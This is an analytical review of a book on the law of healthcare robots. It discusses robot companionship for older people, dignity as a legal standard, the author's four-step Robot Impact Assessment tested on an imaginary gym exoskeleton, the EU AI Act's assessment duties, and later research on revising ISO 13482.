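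Scholars disagree about whether it is wrong for a person to bond with a robot. Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that robots cannot replace human touch, and they worry about friendships with them. Maartje de Graaf replies that nothing seems intrinsically wrong with such a relationship, as long as the person feels well served and finds the robot's behaviour appropriate. Fosch-Villaronga calls this position dangerous, because behaviour that one person welcomes may disgust or shame another. That is a practical problem for designers, but it does not refute de Graaf, because she lets each user judge. A stronger objection is that someone with advanced dementia may be unable to judge.

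Critics also fear that nursing homes treat residents as children when they give them robots that look like soft toys, such as a robotic seal. But many adults enjoy the company of animals, and therapists who bring dogs to nursing homes rarely face the same complaint. The staff's behaviour probably matters more than the robot's shape, for example whether they give a resident the seal because she asked for it or to keep her quiet.

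The European Parliament took up the worry about losing human contact. In the thesis, John's son stops visiting him because the robot is so capable, and even John's doctor sees him remotely. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals add that robots for autistic children could isolate the children further. They rely partly on research about how screens and the internet affect the brain, which is weak evidence about robots, and they acknowledge that long-term studies are missing.

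Defenders reply that critics compare robots with an ideal carer who may not exist. Fosch-Villaronga makes this point against Parliament, noting that some old people have no family and others are alone when they fall. At a workshop in Zurich in 2017, participants asked why governments did not promote a Dutch scheme in which students live in a care home for free in return for being good neighbours. Others answered that students may lack nursing skills, whereas a robot could call an ambulance immediately.

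Some robots also increase contact between people. In one kind of autism therapy, the robot answers a child's questions with "ask your teacher" or "ask your classmate", until the child learns to go straight to the person. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals base their "principle of non-isolation" on this example, under which technology should connect people and never be an end in itself. The principle gives builders a fairly definite design goal, though it suits therapy robots better than feeding arms, whose users may want to be left alone.

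Another proposal would let elderly and disabled people choose contact with a human being instead of a robot. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended this in 2017, and supporters call it a right to meaningful human contact. Fosch-Villaronga considers a similar choice in the thesis and suggests extending the GDPR's right to human intervention in automated decisions. The right would protect people who dislike robots without taking feeding arms away from those who want them. But it would do little in a care home that had already replaced its staff with robots, so someone would have to pay to keep carers available.

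The AI Act does not create such a right, but it does address deception. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Commission's proposal to postpone parts of the Act did not change this duty. According to the preamble, providers should take account of users who are vulnerable because of age or disability. This matters because a resident with dementia may not recognise a robot as a machine, even when it is obvious to a visitor.

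But disclosure addresses only the simplest kind of deception. Aibo's owners knew it was a robot and grieved anyway. The child with the talking doll also knows it is a doll, but needs to learn that a company is listening.

### Can dignity work as a legal test?

Fosch-Villaronga and a co-author later proposed dignity as the overarching standard for healthcare robots. They argue that safety rules leave out privacy, data protection rules leave out loneliness, and ethical guidelines cover everything but cannot be enforced, whereas dignity is both broad and legally binding. They take its minimum content from the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden: every human being has intrinsic worth, other people must respect that worth, and the state exists for individuals, not the reverse. They add that states must protect people's dignity against private companies as well as officials.

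McCrudden himself doubts that dignity gives judges a principled, universal basis for deciding human rights cases. Other critics call the concept meaningless or even harmful to fundamental rights. The two proponents answer by citing the history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its drafters agreed that practices such as torture and slavery were wrong and used dignity to justify prohibiting them, even though they could not agree on a theory of human worth.

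Courts can enforce dignity, even against the wishes of the person it is meant to protect. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on dwarf-throwing because it considered the practice an affront to dignity, although the man who was thrown wanted to keep his job. A judge who thought it degrading to befriend a robot could likewise rule against a nursing home resident who loved hers.

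The minimum content of dignity does little to settle disagreements about feeding robots. A man who hates being fed by another person may feel that a robotic arm restores his dignity, while a critic may say that leaving him to a machine violates it, even though both accept that he has intrinsic worth. The EU's expert group on AI made dignity harder to use as a test in its 2019 ethics guidelines by treating it as absolute, which would prevent a court from weighing a robot's benefits against its drawbacks.

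The proposal also conflicts with Fosch-Villaronga's central claim, because if "respect privacy" is too abstract for someone building an exoskeleton, "respect dignity" is even more abstract. He and his co-author concede that further research must clarify what dignity requires.

The drafters' method is more promising than the concept of dignity. The AI Act takes a similar approach when it bans particular forms of manipulation, since a company can comply without a theory of human worth. Lawmakers could draw up a similar list for care robots, which might ban using a robot to impersonate a dead relative without consent, or counting a robot's visits as human contact in a care home.

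## How does the Robot Impact Assessment work, and how was the book received?

The Robot Impact Assessment has four steps. Developers, working with lawyers, describe the setting in which people will use the robot, describe the robot itself, identify the risks, and decide what to do about each one. The thesis explains the earlier version and tests it on imaginary robots.

### What it takes from other assessments

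The basic sequence comes from ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management published in 2009. An organisation identifies a risk, analyses it and decides whether to act on it, consulting the people concerned throughout. The standard suits any organisation, so it does not specify which risks to look for. Specialists have written narrower assessments for privacy, surveillance, health and the environment.

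In the thesis, Fosch-Villaronga considers whether the builder of a care robot could simply use a privacy assessment or a surveillance assessment. The surveillance assessment is broader because it includes economic, financial and psychological effects and focuses on groups more than individuals. But neither would cover accidents that involve no human error, or which tasks people should hand over to a machine.

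He also looks at an ethical framework by Aimee van Wynsberghe, which helps designers build the values of good care into a robot. He calls it pioneering but objects that it has no connection with the law. His own assessment is meant to cover both ethics and law.

### The four steps

Developers start with the context, which has three parts. The first is the robot's purpose, which affects the requirements that apply. An exoskeleton for rehabilitation is a medical device, while a research project usually needs approval from an ethics board. The second is the institution, including who makes decisions there, who is responsible for what, and which other companies it has contracts with. The third is the network behind the robot, since some robots depend on a constant connection to remote computers.

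Next, developers describe the robot's hardware, software and connections. They record whether it interacts with people through touch, conversation or a lasting relationship, how much it does without instructions, and who is in charge of it. They also note whether people might use it elsewhere, for example if a patient takes it home but it still sends data to the hospital. Fosch-Villaronga expects them to find these two steps easy because they know their own product.

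The third step is harder for them because it requires legal and ethical knowledge. They work with legal experts and the people the robot will affect to imagine "feared events", such as a robot mistaking a bottle of cleaning product for a drink. They sort these under the thesis's eight headings, from safety to justice.

In the fourth step, they choose among four responses to each risk. They can avoid it, as the Asturias hospital did by giving its delivery robots separate corridors. They can also reduce it with protective measures like those in ISO 13482, transfer it to an insurer, or accept it. Fosch-Villaronga focuses on reduction. He points out that a technical measure may solve a non-technical problem, and that one measure may address several risks. For instance, a wheeled carrier that can make calls helps passengers who are stranded or lonely.

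### ExoKool goes to the gym

ExoKool is an imaginary exoskeleton for the legs that combines features of three real research projects. Fosch-Villaronga places it in RoboGym, an imaginary gym for older people whose 345 registered members have an average age of 65. Members can bring their own exoskeletons or download their personal settings to the gym's devices. The trainers have ordinary fitness certificates and no special training with exoskeletons. All the robots connect to the gym's server, although different companies make them.

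ExoKool picks up electrical signals from the wearer's body and moves the legs in time with them. It walks at 4.5 km/h and climbs stairs, and its battery lasts 300 minutes. It fits people between 160 and 190 cm tall who weigh less than 80 kg. It can supply up to 60 percent of the force, so the wearer cannot overpower it. Fosch-Villaronga chose this level to make the safety problem harder.

He then tells a short story under each heading and ends the chapter with a long table of recommendations. The stories follow, with some of the recommendations.

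| Heading | What happens | What the thesis recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Paola's gait changes in class, she becomes frightened, and she later falls on the stairs | Balance control, and signals confirming that the robot has understood the next movement |
| Consumer robotics | Two beginners do not feel in control of the device | Design that takes account of how safe and comfortable users feel |
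| Liability | David's leg pain appears after he has left the gym | Sensors that give doctors reliable information about his movements |
| User rights | Members' settings pass between devices, and the maker updates the robots every two months | Renewable consent and limits on the maker's use of the data |
| Autonomy | Francesco sneezes at a bus stop, the robot starts walking towards the traffic, and he cannot reach the stop button on his back | A stop button within the wearer's reach |
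| Dignity | The robot leads a disoriented man home through narrow streets, and he is afraid | Personalised devices, and training centres where users meet other people |
| Ethics | The robot decides to go downstairs, and a trainer does not know how to help | Limits on what the robot may decide without permission, and a new code of ethics for the gym |
| Justice | Wilma falls on a freshly mopped floor because only the deluxe model can handle slippery ground | The same level of safety at every price |

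Francesco's story shows the method at its best. One of the real prototypes behind ExoKool has its stop button on the wearer's back, but the Machinery Directive requires quick access to such controls. The assessment therefore connects a specific danger with a legal rule and a design change that a designer told only to respect autonomy might never have considered.

The other results vary more in quality. The recommendations under dignity do not help a frightened man in a narrow street. Under justice, the thesis recommends cheap exoskeletons and equal safety in all models, but it does not explain how a maker should pay for the extra safety. Some entries are requests to lawmakers, such as for clear rules on people bringing their own devices to a gym. Others restate the problem, including the recommendation that roboticists work towards recognising the wearer's intentions with complete reliability.

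The method can also expose a mismatch between a robot and its setting. RoboGym has 27 overweight members, some of whom probably exceed ExoKool's weight limit. When he considers justice, Fosch-Villaronga notes that the height and weight limits could discriminate against some users, and he recommends a wider range of sizes. He could have found this problem by comparing the first two steps, before devising any hypothetical accidents.

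### Which risks come first?

The ExoKool table has columns for risks and recommendations but gives no likelihood or severity for any risk, so a fall on the stairs has the same status as the amount of plastic in the frame. This is a serious omission for a method derived from ISO 31000, under which an organisation should analyse its risks and judge them against criteria. A small company that cannot carry out every recommendation needs such ratings to decide where to start.

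Fosch-Villaronga acknowledges that makers lack data on how often exoskeletons harm their users. He calls for more, and asks whether society should allow accidents to happen in order to collect it. But a rough ranking of problems does not require accident statistics. Massardi and colleagues produced one from their survey respondents' ratings, and the most frequent problem they found, misalignment, does not appear by name in the ExoKool table. Imagined scenarios reveal dramatic events well but may miss problems that users meet every day.

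### Cost, checking and the robot seal

The thesis contains no estimate of the time or money an assessment takes. The ExoKool chapter is about 50 pages long, and Fosch-Villaronga, who is a lawyer, warns that engineers will have to check some of its technical details. A real developer would also have to pay for legal advice and consultation.

David Wright and Paul De Hert had already discussed the objection that compulsory privacy assessments add costs, restrict companies' freedom and conflict with the aim of reducing regulation. Fosch-Villaronga replies that complex systems may need complex analysis, and that the EU decided to make privacy assessments compulsory anyway. That decision shows that lawmakers will accept the cost of a narrow assessment in some cases, but not that a small robotics company could afford one with eight headings.

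Fosch-Villaronga also proposes a "robot seal", a certificate that would show users a robot complies with the latest rules. He compares it to organic food, which has to meet stricter rules but sells more every year, according to figures from an American trade association. The comparison depends on buyers trusting the seal and being willing to pay more for a robot that has it. Organic labels in the EU have a law and a system of inspections behind them.

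It is unclear who would inspect robots. The thesis mentions internal and external audits and a possible European robot agency, but in practice developers would assess their own products. A private certifier could issue the seal, but unless the law made certifiers accountable for their mistakes, the seal would have the same weaknesses that Fosch-Villaronga sees in the certification of Resyone.

Without a legal duty, builders who prefer to try first and ask for forgiveness later have little reason to do the assessment, so it will mostly attract those who are already careful. Fosch-Villaronga suggests that an assessment could help a company avoid liability. It could also increase the company's liability, since a court might order it to disclose a document in which it had identified a danger that it then ignored. That possibility gives a company a reason not to write down its findings, as well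 as a good reason to act on them.

### The AI Act's assessment

The AI Act requires a procedure that looks similar, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry it out before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. They describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

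These contents resemble Fosch-Villaronga's steps, but the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not its maker. A public care home would need such an assessment for a therapy robot that recognises residents' emotions, but a family using the same robot at home would not. The duty also does not cover robots that are high-risk only because they are medical devices or machines with AI in a safety function, which would exclude many exoskeletons and person carriers. The Commission's proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk AI would delay this duty too.

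The Act's requirement of a risk management system is a closer equivalent for makers. Providers of high-risk AI must identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. This makes part of what Fosch-Villaronga wanted legally binding, but it does not cover all eight of his headings, and it leaves out robots that contain no AI or are not high-risk.

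### Sending the findings back to regulators

Developers can carry out the Robot Impact Assessment at any stage, from the first idea to after launch, and repeat it as the robot changes. If developers and lawyers find that a rule is missing or does not fit, they would report the problem to the responsible authority and ask it to comment.

Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg (2018), in *"Regulation, I presume?" said the robot*, argue that regulators lose much of what developers learn because there is no formal channel between them. To create one, they propose a model that combines an impact assessment before people use a robot with an evaluation of the law afterwards. The results would support temporary benchmarks for new robots and make the law easier to revise. They warn that merely creating an agency to coordinate everyone could be ineffective.

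A second paper with Heldeweg, cited in Fosch-Villaronga and Grau Ruiz's *Expert Considerations for the Regulation of Assistive Robotics* (2019), links the two kinds of evaluation through shared data. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia also favour collecting impact assessments in shared repositories. If many exoskeleton makers reported trouble with the same clause of a standard, regulators could see that the clause was at fault. But the makers would have to disclose their problems in a database that competitors or courts might read.

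In the LIAISON project, Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga tried a simpler channel, asking whether tools that help developers comply with the law could also collect information for policymakers. They started with an existing website that guides developers to the relevant directives, standards and safety tests, and invited its users to report gaps and contradictions. The project covered personal care, rehabilitation and agricultural robots. Many developers said they could not tell which rules applied, especially if a robot was partly a care product and partly a medical device. These responses add broader evidence for Fosch-Villaronga's account of developers' confusion.

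### From experiments to the revision of ISO 13482

In *Science for Robot Policy* (2025), Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues turn this work into a five-step model. Researchers first identify the law that applies to a robot, then look for risks in published studies, consultations and less formal sources such as blogs and policy reports. They test those risks in simulators, at test sites, in everyday settings or on the market, and organise the results into usable information. "Knowledge brokers", who understand both science and policymaking, then turn that information into advice for regulators. The testing is the main advance on the Robot Impact Assessment, which developers could complete without observing any users.

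The article's main evidence on ISO 13482 comes from PROPELLING, a project that tested exoskeletons in controlled conditions to see whether the standard covered real hazards. The researchers measured signs of stress in users and concluded that the standard should recognise fear of falling as a hazard. They also found that an abrupt protective stop on stairs or a slope can make the wearer lose balance. Both results support concerns about fear and the stop button that the ExoKool chapter raised only through a story.

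The tests also showed that the robots and the test procedures took too little account of differences in body shape, gender, age and disability. The researchers proposed that the revised standard give manufacturers more guidance on designing for different users. The European Commission gave the research an EU Product Safety Award.

It is harder to tell whether the research changed the standard, because Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report the proposals but not whether ISO accepted them. They attribute the revision to the standard's unclear categories and the growth of the technology, which would have been reasons to revise it even without the research. They also do not report the number of participants or any stress measurements, so readers cannot judge from the article how strong the evidence on fear is.

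They also acknowledge that experiments are expensive, that results from a test site may not hold elsewhere, that politicians may ignore good evidence, and that companies may hide incidents for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. To judge the model's success, they suggest asking stakeholders whether it is useful and counting publications, citations and attempts to repeat it with other robots. Most of these would measure researchers' interest in the model. A better test would be whether a standards committee changed a clause because of an experiment, and whether fewer people then got hurt.

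### Reviews and citations

Searches found no independent review of *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law*, although one may exist in a journal they did not cover. The available praise comes from promotional material. *Ethics and law applied to integrating robot systems and Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by the Leiden-Delft-Erasmus alliance, which includes the author's university, calls the book a valuable addition to the literature and the first to bring together the legal and regulatory aspects of personal care robots.

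*Science for Robot Policy* cites the book repeatedly for the claims that existing laws cover robots unevenly, that ISO 13482 neglects the psychological risks of social robots, and that a robot's nature and use determine which law applies. Because these are self-citations, they show that the book's criticisms of the law still guide its author's research six years later, but not that other scholars accept them. The article does not cite the book for the Robot Impact Assessment or include the procedure among the five steps of its new model.
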